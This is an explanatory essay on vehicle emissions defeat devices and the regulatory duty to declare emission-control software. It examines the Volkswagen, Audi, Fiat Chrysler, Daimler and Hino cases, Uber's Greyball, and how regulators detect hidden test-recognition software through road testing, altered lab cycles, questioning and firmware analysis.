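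If a profile allowed between 5 and 7 kilometers after 600 seconds (made-up figures), a car that had covered 9 kilometers by then would be outside it, and the software recorded this. Once the car had been outside every profile at some point, the software ruled out a test and weakened the emission controls. Early versions of the software had no such profiles. Later versions had seven and then ten, and for three of the ten the software could also rule out a test if the driver kept the wheel turned more than 20 degrees for about a second.

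The table shows three entries that Volkswagen could have written for this software. The two dishonest ones are hypothetical.

| Item | Truthful entry | Entry based on the name | Entry claiming protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Temperatures, air pressure, time, distance and, later, steering angle | Same | Same |
| Controls | EGR and cleaning of the NOx trap | Fuel injection | EGR and cleaning of the NOx trap |
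| Trigger | The drive no longer matches any stored test profile | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effect | NOx rises to as much as 35 times the standard | None stated | "Some increase in NOx" |
| Reason | The car cannot run its full controls on the road for long | Quieter engine | Prevents clogging of the particulate filter |
| Exception claimed | None available | None available | Protection against damage |

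A truthful declaration would have ended Volkswagen's application. The device's triggers matched the test cycle, so the emissions controls weakened in exactly the conditions the test leaves out, and the exception for conditions covered by the test could not apply. Volkswagen admitted its supervisors knew that if they disclosed the device, the company would not receive certificates and could not sell any of the cars.

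The acoustic name would not have justified the software on the declaration form, because noise reduction is not a permitted reason for weakening emission controls. The closest exception is for starting the engine. Audi's original technique did quieten the engine at start-up, but an engine does not need to be quiet to start. The law does allow a noise-reducing device that leaves the emission controls alone, so to declare the software under that name, Volkswagen would have had to lie about its effect on emissions as well as its purpose.

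Only the claim that the device protected the exhaust system might have worked. It was partly true, because the filter would have clogged and the 2012 failures suggested that staying in test mode damaged the exhaust system. Because thresholds were not expressly required, a busy examiner could have read "time, distance, temperature" beside a plausible account of soot and asked nothing further.

But Volkswagen could not have defended the claim under questioning. Departing from a published speed schedule or turning a corner does not put a filter in more danger. EPA could have demanded the full calibration, and CARB had allegedly asked for each device's effect on emissions as early as 2006. The stated reason would also have implied that the car could not meet the standard for its required lifetime, since its filter would fail unless the car reduced its emission controls in most driving.

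Maryland alleged that Volkswagen had intensively researched whether it could pass the software off as a permitted AECD. It also alleged that in its applications Volkswagen either left the software off the list or, to the extent that it listed anything, falsely described it as active both in tests and on the road. In its admissions, Volkswagen referred only to concealment. Outsiders cannot easily check which version is true because makers can keep their AECD lists confidential, but either would have broken the duty to declare.

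Under the duty, Volkswagen therefore had no lawful way to use its cover story. It could not file the name, and it could not later argue, as its witnesses did in Britain, that nobody had asked it to declare software. Leaving out important information was also an offense. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that aimed partly to violate a section of the Clean Air Act covering both omissions and false statements in required documents.

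The duty did not prevent the fraud, however. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold about 585,000 diesels with defeat devices in the United States from 2009 through 2015. Once Volkswagen had decided to deceive the regulators, one more false form added little to its risk. The company later told a European court, in a shareholder lawsuit that Maryland quoted, that American penalties had seemed to pose "only a moderate cost risk", since the largest earlier fine, against Hyundai and Kia in 2014, came to barely $91 per car. Volkswagen had a reason to play down the risk, because shareholders were accusing it of hiding a danger to the share price. Still, its arithmetic was correct, and a penalty that small will do little to deter a carmaker from breaking the duty.

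### The 3.0-liter engines

Audi's larger diesel engine was another test of the duty to declare, this time under closer scrutiny. Audi, Volkswagen and Porsche models used the engine, which cleaned its exhaust by spraying AdBlue, a solution of urea and water, into it. Volkswagen admitted that the software injected less AdBlue in regular driving than in tests. This allowed a smaller AdBlue tank, which saved trunk space, and a longer interval between services.

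In January 2015, CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with this engine until Audi confirmed that they did not share the smaller engine's problem. Audi employees lied in a presentation on March 24, saying that the models did not have the problem, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

EPA and CARB then tested the cars themselves, and on November 2 EPA issued a notice of violation. Volkswagen replied the same day that it had put no software in these engines "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner" (Glon, *EPA officials find a second defeat device*). Because of the words "in a forbidden manner", the denial did not rule out software that altered emissions in a way the company considered allowed.

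The duty to declare soon made that position impossible to defend. On November 19, Audi met with EPA and admitted that the engine had at least three AECDs it had never disclosed. Audi should have declared the software whether or not it was forbidden. Under questioning, Audi also conceded that one of the three met the American definition of a defeat device.

In a statement published by AudiWorld, Audi gave a technical purpose for each of the three devices. The first, which Audi conceded was a defeat device, managed the temperature of the exhaust-cleaning system. The second was supposed to prevent deposits on the valve that measures out AdBlue, and the third to stop unburnt fuel from poisoning the catalyst. All three purposes sound like ordinary maintenance, and the last two resemble the damage prevention for which the law allows an exception. If Audi had declared those two devices and supported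 them with data before selling the cars, EPA might have approved them.

The company now presented its failure as a paperwork problem. Audi said the devices had not been "sufficiently described and declared". According to Glon, the company argued that the software was legal in Europe and that executives had merely failed to notify the American regulators properly. Maryland alleged that managers had been discussing how to disclose the time and temperature strategies without acknowledging that they were defeat devices. Because most AECDs are harmless, a manufacturer caught with a hidden one can admit that it failed to declare the device and still deny that it meant to deceive regulators.

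That fallback did not last long either. Audi told CARB in May 2016 that two of its undisclosed AECDs contained further elements that affected AdBlue injection. In July it conceded that elements of two of the undisclosed AECDs met the definition of a defeat device. The U.S. Department of Justice's Statement of Facts does not identify the two, but if both were among the three that Audi had described in November, at least one of the remaining maintenance explanations had been incomplete.

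Audi took 17 days to go from denial to admitting that devices were missing from the list, and another eight months to concede what the devices did. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since showing that a device is missing requires only the list, while establishing what it does involves an engineering dispute.

These functions also had dull names. CleanTechnica's *Audi Sacrificed Pollution Control System For High-End Sound System* reports that US authorities, in a 2017 criminal complaint against a former Audi manager, alleged that the hidden software consisted of a "dosing strategy" and a "warm-up function". A cooperating witness cited in the complaint said some employees thought a properly sized AdBlue tank would interfere with features customers liked, such as a high-end sound system. Like "acoustic function", the name "warm-up function" had some truth in it, because a catalyst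 does have to warm up before it works.

### Greyball, which nobody had to declare

Uber, the ride-hailing company, had no duty to declare a comparable mechanism, its Greyball software. Greyball could show selected users a false version of the app, with cars that did not exist, and keep them from getting a ride. Uber described it as a way to enforce its terms of service, for instance against people who meant to harm drivers. The company also used it to avoid officials who ordered rides to catch drivers operating illegally.

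Uber used Greyball in Portland, Oregon, among other places. It started operating there in late 2014 without the city's permission, and inspectors who tried to hail its cars could not get rides and had no way of knowing why. The New York Times revealed the reason in March 2017 in a report on Greyball based on internal documents and accounts from current and former employees.

Uber first defended Greyball, saying that the software denied rides to people who broke its terms of service, including opponents who worked with officials on secret stings. Volkswagen could never have given such an answer about the acoustic function in the United States. Uber could acknowledge the mechanism and argue about its purpose because no law had required the company to describe it beforehand. Within days, though, public criticism led Uber to say that it would stop using Greyball against local regulators.

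Greyball stayed secret for about three years and Volkswagen's software for about seven, and people outside the normal approval process exposed both, so the comparison doesn't show that a declaration duty brings hidden software to light any sooner. Afterward, though, EPA could check the cars against Volkswagen's certified applications. Portland had no filing to consult, so it opened an investigation, demanded that Uber explain how it had used Greyball in the city, and moved to subpoena the company's records.

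## When an undeclared mechanism is found, does its maker's explanation still count?

A US carmaker that leaves a device off its application has broken the law, even if its reason for the device was innocent. The explanation still counts when regulators decide whether the device is also a defeat device, and when prosecutors decide whether anyone committed a crime. Volkswagen confessed before most of these questions mattered. Fiat Chrysler defended its software for years, so its case better shows how much an explanation counts after a regulator finds an undeclared device.

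### Eight functions missing from the list

In November 2015, two months after Volkswagen's confession, EPA told Fiat Chrysler that at least one auxiliary emission control device (AECD) on its vehicles appeared to break the rules. *EPA Suspected Fiat Chrysler Was Using 'Defeat Device' in 2015* (Shepardson, 2017) describes the emails that followed. In January 2016, an EPA director wrote that he was "very concerned about the unacceptably slow pace" of the company's efforts to explain its vehicles' high NOx emissions. A Fiat Chrysler manager replied that the company was working diligently, and that the regulatory and commercial consequences could be significant if EPA identified defeat devices.

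On January 12, 2017, EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 104,000 Ram 1500 pickups and Jeep Grand Cherokees from model years 2014 to 2016, all with the same 3.0-liter diesel engine. The *Notice of Violation* (2017) lists eight AECDs missing from the applications. EPA found most of them through its own investigation.

The functions acted on exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) and selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses urea to turn NOx into nitrogen and water over a catalyst. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which the catalyst stores until it reacts with the NOx. The possible reasons in the table below are general engineering reasons, not Fiat Chrysler's own claims. The last column gives EPA's objections.

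| | Function | Possible engineering reason | EPA's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shuts off EGR at highway speed | Recirculated exhaust displaces fresh air, which a hard-working engine needs | Makes function 4 act more often |
| 2 | Reduces EGR as speed rises | Same | Same |
| 3 | Shuts off EGR to clean the exhaust valves | Soot builds up on valves | Runs on a timer, and SCR cannot always compensate |
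| 4 | Stops urea injection while SCR adapts | The system may need a clean reading to correct its dose | Raises NOx in normal driving, especially with function 8 |
| 5 | Reduces EGR according to estimated engine temperature | Protects an engine that is too hot or too cold | With function 6, weakens the controls at temperatures outside the test |
| 6 | Stops warming the SCR catalyst | A warm catalyst needs no more heating | Runs on a timer |
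| 7 | Switches to other urea dosing modes | Too much urea sends ammonia out of the tailpipe | Raises NOx on hills and under heavy load |
| 8 | Delays refilling the catalyst with ammonia under load | A hot catalyst holds less ammonia | Same |

Functions 4, 5, 7 and 8 have the most plausible reasons, since any maker of a diesel with SCR has to manage the dose and the temperature. Functions 1 and 2 are harder to defend because highway driving is a large part of normal use. Functions 3 and 6 have sensible purposes, but a timer is a poor measure of how dirty a valve is or how warm a catalyst is. It is a better measure of whether a drive has lasted longer than a laboratory test. EPA did not draw that conclusion in the notice, but wrote that neither use of a timer appeared justified to protect the vehicle.

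Most of EPA's objections were to combinations of functions. For example, function 3 turned off EGR while function 7 or 8 kept SCR from compensating. Justifying each function separately would not have justified their combined effect, which the regulation covers.

### Why the omission was enough

In January 2017, EPA wrote that one or more of the eight functions "may be" defeat devices and that it was still investigating. It could act without settling that question because a certificate covers only vehicles that match the maker's application "in all material respects". EPA considered an unlisted AECD a material difference, so in its view none of the 104,000 vehicles had a valid certificate, and Fiat Chrysler had broken the law each time it sold one. The maximum penalty was $44,539 per violation.

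This argument does not depend on the functions' purpose or on whether anyone meant to deceive. CARB, which issued a parallel notice, took the same view in *Fiat-Chrysler notified of violations of federal and California air quality regulations*.

Both agencies then required the company to explain itself. CARB said Fiat Chrysler next had to justify the devices and might face further violations if it could not. EPA wrote that the functions would be defeat devices unless the company established that an exception applied, which it had so far failed to do "despite having the opportunity".

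Fiat Chrysler therefore had to explain to EPA both why each function existed and why it was not on the list. *EPA says Fiat Chrysler didn't disclose emissions software* (Biesecker and Krishner, 2017) reports that, according to EPA, a year of discussions had produced no suitable explanation for the omissions. A stronger engineering case for a function also makes its omission look stranger, because if the function really protected the engine, the company had every reason to list it and claim the exception.

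EPA's argument is open to challenge over the word "material", because a carmaker could argue that a trivial unlisted function, such as one that slightly improves emissions, does not make a vehicle materially different from the one described in its application. Fiat Chrysler settled, so no court decided the point in its case.

The omission didn't make enforcement fast either, as fourteen months passed between EPA's first warning and its notice. The notice was only an allegation, but it had immediate effects. Fiat Chrysler's shares fell more than 16 percent that day. The company also needed new certificates for its 2017 diesels, and in June 2017 it was still waiting for regulators to approve the software that would let it sell them.

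### From the notice to the guilty plea

The Justice Department sued on May 23, 2017. EPA had continued its investigation after the notice, and the government now alleged that the vehicles contained defeat devices. In the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2017), the omission and the cheating were separate claims with separate requirements:

- **Uncertified vehicles.** The company sold vehicles that did not match their applications, because of the unlisted AECDs.
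- **Defeat parts.** It made or installed parts whose principal effect was to bypass or disable emission controls, and it knew or should have known this.
- **Disabled controls.** It made emission controls inoperative before selling the vehicles.
- **Reporting.** It withheld information that EPA needed to judge whether it was complying.

The government could win the first and last claims without proving the purpose of the software. The first claim, for selling uncertified vehicles, also carried a much higher maximum penalty than the claim about defeat parts. For sales up to November 2, 2015, the maximum was $37,500 for each uncertified vehicle and $3,750 for each defeat part in each vehicle. Even at the $37,500 rate, which was lower than the rate for later sales, the maximum penalty for the first claim was about $3.9 billion.

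The complaint also lists Function 1, the full EGR shut-off at highway speed, as undeclared only for model year 2014, and Fiat Chrysler told EPA that later models did not have it. It lists Function 2, the gradual reduction in EGR as speed rises, as undeclared only for 2015 and 2016. The company seems to have replaced one with the other and left both off its lists. A company that forgets an entry can add it the next year, so a repeated omission is harder to excuse as an oversight.

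The two sides settled on January 10, 2019. Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay a civil penalty of $305 million, repair the vehicles and offset their excess pollution, according to EPA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Clean Air Act Civil Settlement Information Sheet* (2019). The penalty came to about $3,000 per vehicle. Volkswagen had once cited $91 per car as the largest American fine up to that time. Fiat Chrysler also had to separate emissions testing staff from vehicle designers and train employees on what they must disclose to EPA.

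However, the company settled without any "admission of any issue of fact or law" on the violations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Consent Decree* (2019). The company still maintained that it had not engaged in "any deliberate scheme to install defeat devices".

The repair is some evidence about whether the vehicles had needed the functions. It changed only the software, according to EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*, and the repaired vehicles met the standards on the road as well as in the laboratory. The original hardware could therefore have met the standards all along, so Fiat Chrysler can't have needed all eight functions as it had originally set them. But the settlement required the company to remove the defeat devices and only to modify the other undisclosed features. Some of the eight probably had a legitimate part that EPA would have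 approved if the company had declared it. This time Fiat Chrysler did declare its software. Three days before the settlement, it gave the regulators four documents that listed and described the AECDs in the repaired vehicles.

The criminal case contradicted the company's account of its intentions. In June 2017 its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, had said he was confident that "there was no intention on our part" to install anything like Volkswagen's device. On June 3, 2022, the company's American subsidiary, FCA US, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. According to the Justice Department's *FCA US LLC Enters Guilty Plea to Fraud Conspiracy*, FCA US had purposely calibrated the emission controls to produce less NOx in official tests than in customers' normal driving, and had called its manipulation of one of the controls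 "cycle detection" and "cycle beating". It agreed to pay about $300 million more.

Emanuele Palma, an engineer, pleaded guilty in July 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Automaker Official Agrees to Plead Guilty to Conspiring to Violate the Clean Air Act*, he admitted agreeing with others not to tell EPA about T_Eng, a function that changed the rate of EGR. T_Eng may be function 5 in EPA's list, which reduced EGR based on estimated engine temperature. Two other managers were awaiting extradition in April 2024, and the charges against them are allegations.

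The guilty pleas therefore establish deliberate cheating and concealment, but not that all eight functions were illicit. No court decided which of them were defeat devices. EPA was able to charge the omission in January 2017, more than five years before the company admitted its purpose.

### Daimler and Hino

The government used the same structure against Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz. It sued in September 2020 over more than 250,000 diesel vans and cars, and lodged an agreed settlement the same day. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the settlement in March 2021, and its *Memorandum Opinion* sets out four types of violation. The first was that Daimler had failed to disclose many AECDs, so its vehicles had no valid certificate. The second was that it had installed defeat devices. California's part of the settlement likewise prohibits Daimler from selling vehicles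 with undisclosed AECDs or with defeat devices, so an undisclosed device breaches it even if the device is harmless.

Daimler agreed to a civil penalty of $875 million, or roughly $3,500 per vehicle, and denied the allegations. According to PBS NewsHour's *Automaker Daimler AG to pay $1.5 billion to settle emissions cheating probes*, the company stressed that the settlements did not determine that its vehicles used defeat devices, and that it had never received a notice of violation. Even if both points are true, they don't answer the charge that Daimler left devices out of its applications. The judge did not rule on that charge either, because a court reviewing a settlement considers only whether the terms are fair, reasonable and in the public interest.

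California alleged that Hino, a Japanese truck maker, had based its applications on fabricated, altered or omitted data, according to CARB's *Hino CA Partial Consent Decree* (2025). It also alleged that the engines contained undisclosed auxiliary emission control devices, or changes that Hino had made during or after production without reporting them. It claimed that only some of these had pushed NOx emissions above California's limits, so the state evidently thought it could charge a company for an undisclosed device without showing that the device caused extra pollution.

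In all three cases, the government also accused the company of something more serious than the omission, either defeat devices or fabricated data, so the cases don't show how it would treat a company whose only fault was a harmless missing entry. It would probably treat such a company more leniently, since the penalties it sought were maximums and it had discretion over what to accept.

### What an omission is worth as evidence

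A company's failure to declare a mechanism can also be evidence of what the mechanism is for. The more often honest companies make such omissions, the weaker the evidence. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose carmakers have installed 1,000 mechanisms that affect emissions, and 100 of them, or 10 percent, are illicit. A regulator finds one at random. If the law requires no declaration, all 1,000 are undeclared, and the chance that this one is illicit is still 10 percent.

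Now suppose the law requires makers to declare every mechanism. Cheats leave out 90 percent of their 100 illicit mechanisms, and honest firms carelessly leave out 5 percent of their 900 legitimate ones. The lists then omit 90 illicit mechanisms and 45 legitimate ones. If the regulator finds one of these 135, the chance that it is illicit is about 67 percent (90/135).

| Invented scenario | Illicit and undeclared | Legitimate and undeclared | Chance that an undeclared mechanism is illicit |
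|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to declare | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Cheats omit 90%, honest firms 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Cheats omit 90%, honest firms 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| Cheats omit 20%, honest firms 5% | 20 | 45 | 31% |

The strength of an omission as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates of omission. In the second row, a cheat is 18 times as likely as an honest firm to leave a mechanism out, so an omission turns odds of 1 to 9 that the firm is cheating into odds of 2 to 1. In the third row, honest firms find the rule confusing and omit half of their mechanisms. The ratio falls to 1.8, and the regulator learns very little from an omission, although the cheats behave exactly as before. The duty is therefore useful as evidence only if honest firms comply with it, which they can do only if the definition is clear enough to follow.

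Eight omissions may be closer to one piece of evidence than to eight, because a single misunderstanding about what counts as an AECD could have kept them all off the same form. If omissions were independent of each other, just two would raise the chance in the second row from 67 to 97 percent.

The example also assumes that the regulator is equally likely to find either kind of mechanism. In practice, EPA looks for vehicles that pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, so what it finds is more likely to be illicit even before it checks the list.

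### How an honest company might omit a device

Carmakers can reasonably argue that honest omissions are common, first because the software is complex. An engine computer contains many values that a manufacturer can set, and several companies may help set them. Fiat Chrysler got its engine computers and their software from Bosch. Its affiliate VM Motori calibrated the software and supplied information for the applications, which FCA US submitted. The employee who fills in the form may not know about every threshold that someone at another company has changed.

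The definition of an AECD also causes problems. It covers devices that sense "any other parameter", so almost any conditional rule that affects the emission controls seems to qualify. It is unclear whether a maker should list 20 small temperature adjustments separately or as one strategy. If the maker combines them, a regulator who later isolates one may call it undisclosed.

Vehicles also need protection, as CARB acknowledged in its announcement. An engineer who sees a function as basic engine protection may not consider it an emission device, even if it changes emissions.

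These arguments were weaker for Fiat Chrysler than they might be for others. EPA pointed out that it had told carmakers in a 1978 circular that computer software and calibrations could be AECDs, so the company could hardly argue that the rule covered only hardware. The company had submitted a list of AECDs for every model year in question, so it knew about the duty. Palma admitted that he knew T_Eng was properly subject to EPA regulation. His admission rules out an honest mistake about T_Eng, but the public admissions leave more room for an honest mistake about the other functions.

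Palma's lawyer told a court in 2019 that "This is not the VW case", and he was right that the technology differed. Volkswagen's software compared each drive with stored profiles of the official tests, which no honest engineer needs to do. The eight functions in EPA's notice responded to speed, temperature, load and time, as ordinary engine software does. Such functions are more likely to have an innocent explanation, but a false one is also easier to invent.

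### A false reason on the form

A cheat who knows that an omission can be used as evidence can instead declare the mechanism and lie about its purpose. The last row of the table shows the result if most cheats do this. They omit only 20 of their 100 illicit mechanisms and declare the other 80, with false reasons, among 855 legitimate ones. About 9 percent of declared mechanisms are then illicit, compared with about 1 percent when cheats mostly stay silent. The list does little to separate good mechanisms from bad ones, so the regulator has to test the reasons.

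Prosecutors alleged that Fiat Chrysler employees prepared reasons of this kind. FleetOwner's *U.S. brings first Fiat diesel charges, indicting engineer* (2019) reports that Palma, the indicted engineer, allegedly wrote in a June 2013 email that he wanted the strategy active but did not "want to disclose the t engine". If regulators asked, employees were allegedly supposed to describe T_Eng as a way to warm up a cold engine and avoid any suggestion that it recognized test cycles.

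Palma and his colleagues allegedly came up with a second story later. They would say that the controls were easing off during the official test because the engine was warming up and a second emission control system was becoming more efficient. Palma's supervisor was apparently delighted, and replied that they would "'baptize' t-engine as an efficiency factor of the SCR system". Palma later pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy. His plea covers the decision to hide T_Eng but does not confirm every detail of these emails.

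The second story was plausible because a compliant diesel may behave the same way. A cold SCR catalyst converts little NOx, so the engine relies on EGR at first and can use less of it once the catalyst is hot. An examiner who read this in an application would have found it familiar. To show it was false, the examiner would have had to obtain the calibration and check whether EGR depended on the catalyst's efficiency or on something else that changed at the right moment in the test.

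Because of the deception, EPA certified these vehicles for three model years, in September 2013, September 2014 and July 2015. FCA US later admitted that it had submitted false and misleading applications and had misled regulators both in person and in its answers to their written questions. EPA's questions alone were therefore not enough to uncover the deception.

The duty to explain did at least make the lies easier to punish later. Fiat Chrysler's lies became part of the crime because it told them to regulators to get its certificates. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if it had told them only to journalists. The threat to individuals was weaker. Palma was sentenced to one day in prison, which he had already served.

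European carmakers could defend their temperature-dependent controls openly. Renault's claim that its controls protected the engine still counted in full, even though it came only after French tests had found high emissions, because Renault had not omitted the controls from any declaration. A duty to declare would have forced Renault to explain itself earlier, but it could have given the same explanation on a form and left the examiner with the same engineering dispute. The European Union's top court did more to weaken this defense by narrowing the exception to sudden and exceptional damage. Under that test, an examiner does not have to decide whether a maker is sincerely worried about gradual clogging, because gradual clogging would not justify the controls.

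## How do regulators find software that a carmaker did not declare?

Regulators usually start with a car that pollutes more on the road than in the laboratory, then work out why. The official test could not reveal this gap in Volkswagen's rigged diesels, which went on sale in model year 2009. University researchers reported the gap in 2014, a year before the company confessed.

### Why certification missed it

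EPA gave its Office of Inspector General three reasons for not catching Volkswagen sooner, according to the office's report *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). Diesels were a very small share of American cars, so the agency had not watched them especially closely. Volkswagen had not declared the software. EPA also used only the standard test cycles when it checked a carmaker's results.

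Carmakers ran most of the tests, and EPA's checks could catch a carmaker that misreported its results. But Volkswagen accurately reported its results, and any laboratory that followed the published test cycle would have obtained similar ones.

EPA tried to make certification more realistic by increasing the number of test cycles from one in 1972 to five, which closed some gaps. Contag and colleagues recount that from 1991 to 1995, General Motors' Cadillacs treated a running air conditioner as a sign that no test was under way, because laboratories then tested cars with it off. One of the five cycles is now run with the air conditioner on. But EPA publishes every new cycle, so a carmaker can program a car to recognize it. Some of the Volkswagen firmware that Contag and colleagues examined contained profiles matching the American tests for city driving, highway driving, hard acceleration and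 air conditioning.

Outside experts told the inspector general that there had been no clear warning sign. They had assumed that American penalties and the risk to a company's reputation would deter fraud. But Volkswagen had already faced an enforcement case in 1974 for failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars.

### Measuring exhaust on the road

A small, inexpensive study alerted EPA. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, asked West Virginia University to test European-style diesels sold in the United States. One of the researchers, Thiruvengadam (2019), said the award was about $69,000 and that serendipity had played a major role.

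Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three diesels certified to the same American standard. They used a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analyzers that rides in the car and samples its exhaust. They found no fault codes in any of the cars, and each had covered less than 15,000 miles, so worn-out catalysts were unlikely to explain high readings. They drove five routes in California, covering a highway, three city centers and a mountain road, and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. CARB also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

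| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx control | Trap | Urea injection | Urea injection |
| NOx in the laboratory city test | About half the standard | Just over a third of the standard | Not tested |
| NOx on the five routes | 15 to 35 times the standard | 5 to 20 times the standard | At or below the standard, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

On these figures, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometer on the road as in the laboratory. The road emissions were higher even though the researchers started their drives with a warm engine, while the official test includes a cold start, when emissions are normally higher.

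Road measurements can't identify the cause of such a gap. Thompson and colleagues noticed that car A emitted 19 to 90 percent more NOx while it was burning soot out of its particulate filter, and they speculated that its NOx trap was filling up meanwhile. That explanation is sensible, but it could account for only part of the excess, because even a 90 percent rise is less than a doubling and car A exceeded the standard at least 15-fold.

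The researchers did not accuse anyone or name the cars, and they warned that their conclusions applied only to these three. After EPA had made its allegations, the university identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

Road results also vary a lot with hills, traffic and the driver. Car B averaged 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometer on its long trip, with a standard deviation of 0.21. It met the standard on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometers per hour. Car C complied almost everywhere but failed badly on the mountain road. A regulator who treated every high reading as fraud would therefore accuse some makers whose cars emitted more only because they were climbing.

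One way to reduce this problem is to test the same cars on the road and on a chassis dynamometer. The university later did this with five Fiat Chrysler diesels from model years 2014 and 2015, as Besch, Chalagalla and Carder describe in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*.

Regulators can also measure many more cars by using remote sensing instruments beside a road, which test the exhaust of each car that passes. The instruments record only a moment of each drive, but over thousands of cars, a car model with consistently high emissions should stand out. Colorado had been collecting such data, and a later analysis found anomalies in its Volkswagen readings from before the West Virginia study, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. EPA used such data only occasionally, partly because there was so much of it and its quality was uncertain. ICCT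 (2020) still listed unidentified defeat devices among the things that more real-world data could help reveal.

### Changing the test in the laboratory

In September 2015, EPA told carmakers to expect "special testing" beyond the standard cycles. The agency can alter a standard cycle, create a new one, or test the car on the road with portable instruments.

A laboratory can keep temperature, load and speed the same while changing only the signs that software might use to recognize a test. Volkswagen's detector, for example, ruled out a test once the car's drive no longer matched any stored profile of time and distance. A technician could drive the car on the rollers in a pattern that no official test contains, then run the standard cycle without switching off the engine. A car without such a detector should emit about as much as it normally does on that cycle with a warm engine. A Volkswagen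 with the detector would have emitted far more under the same conditions. If a device relies on a timer, the technician can run the cycle twice in a row.

ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) set out a seven-step method that uses only vehicle tests to find suspicious changes in calibration, and demonstrated it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. Such tests can only raise suspicion. If emissions jump after 25 minutes, the examiner knows that something changes then, but the maker may have a valid reason for it.

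Special testing can also miss a device if testers don't think to vary the condition that triggers it. A carmaker that knows the variations in advance can prepare for them, so the inspector general advised EPA to tell carmakers its general approach without revealing its methods.

### Asking the maker

Once a test has shown that a car's behavior changes, the regulator can ask the maker why. Even a false answer is useful if it implies something the regulator can test. Suppose a maker blames high road emissions on hot weather. The regulator can run the standard cycle in a heated laboratory, and if emissions stay low, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The regulator can then ask narrower questions, eventually asking how much urea the software injects at each moment and which inputs determine the amount. Volkswagen ran out of false explanations at about the point when CARB's questions became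 this specific.

This method works only if the regulator can withhold something the carmaker needs, as CARB and EPA can by refusing to certify next year's cars. A university has no such power and can only write to the carmaker. The method is also slow because every false answer takes time to check.

Regulators also warn a carmaker when they question it. Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen Passat firmware apparently released in December 2014, after CARB had begun investigating. Its stored profiles matched more official tests than those in any other firmware they examined. Some were so loose that many ordinary drives would also match them, so the software combined those profiles with its steering check.

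### Reading the engine computer's software

A more direct method is to examine the firmware, the software stored in the engine computer. Contag and colleagues did this without help from Volkswagen or from Bosch, which made the computer. They worked from three kinds of material:

- **Function sheets.** These are Bosch's diagrams and descriptions of what each part of the software does.
- **Calibration files.** These link the names in the documentation to places in the computer's memory, so a reader can look up the values a carmaker chose.
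- **Firmware images.** These are copies of the code itself, in a form written for the machine. Many came from a Volkswagen website for repair shops, and others from car enthusiasts.

The researchers could not be certain that the documents from enthusiasts were genuine, but they checked that key parts, including the acoustic condition, matched the code.

After working out by hand how Volkswagen's detector operated, they wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for the same logic in other firmware. It works in four steps:

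1. It finds a standard function that reads a value off a curve. Engine software uses this function constantly for ordinary purposes, and it looks much the same in every image.
2. It looks for two uses of the function that take the same input but read different curves. In Volkswagen's detector, the input is the time since the engine started.
3. It keeps the pairs whose results serve as a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity, which in this case is the distance driven.
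4. It compares the two curves with official test cycles. Published cycles give speed at each moment, so the program adds up the speeds to get distance. If the distance stays between the curves, the profile matches that test.

For example, a test that averages 36 kilometers per hour over its first 600 seconds covers 6 kilometers, so it fits a profile that allows between 5 and 7 kilometers at that point. The program repeats this comparison along the cycle but ignores the last 10 percent. Some of Volkswagen's profiles ended slightly before the test did, and a switch that late would hardly have affected the result.

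Contag and colleagues chose this approach partly because a carmaker would find it hard to deny that software containing such profiles checks for official tests.

The researchers ran the program on 963 Volkswagen firmware images and successfully analyzed 924, at an average of less than two minutes each. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44 percent. At least one stored profile was active in 333 of these, and the carmaker had apparently switched off every profile in the other 73. An examiner therefore needs the calibration as well as the code. In 247 images, the program confirmed that the detector's result changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation (EGR). These figures come from a collection of files, many of them for European cars, and do not measure the share of Volkswagens on the road that cheated.

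CurveDiff would have missed a different device that the researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X, a diesel sold in Europe. The software had two sets of rules for requesting that the car clean its NOx trap, and one of them stopped working 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) after the engine started. The official European test at the time lasted just under 20 minutes. After the cutoff, the car cleaned its trap less often.

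Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. The company might have defended that statement narrowly, since a timer doesn't detect anything about a laboratory. But the function sheet labeled the two sets of rules "homologation cycle", meaning the official approval test, and "real driving". Those labels make an innocent explanation of the timer much harder to believe than one for a function named after engine noise.

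Firmware analysis can reveal what triggers a mechanism and sometimes its purpose, which exhaust measurements cannot do. Its main weakness is that an automated search finds only the kind of logic it was written to find, so a clean result rules out only the devices the examiner knew to look for. CurveDiff examined one software function at a time, so a maker could have hidden a detector from it by dividing the logic among several functions. Reading code also cannot reveal a physical trick, such as overinflating the tires for a test.

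### Comparing the gap with the list

All these methods are more useful when a carmaker has filed a declaration, because examiners then know which differences to expect. Without one, a difference between road and laboratory emissions is hard to interpret. The British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models after the Volkswagen scandal, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. On average, they emitted more than six times the limit. Many carmakers openly said their devices were exempt, and the authorities had no earlier declarations to compare with these claims.

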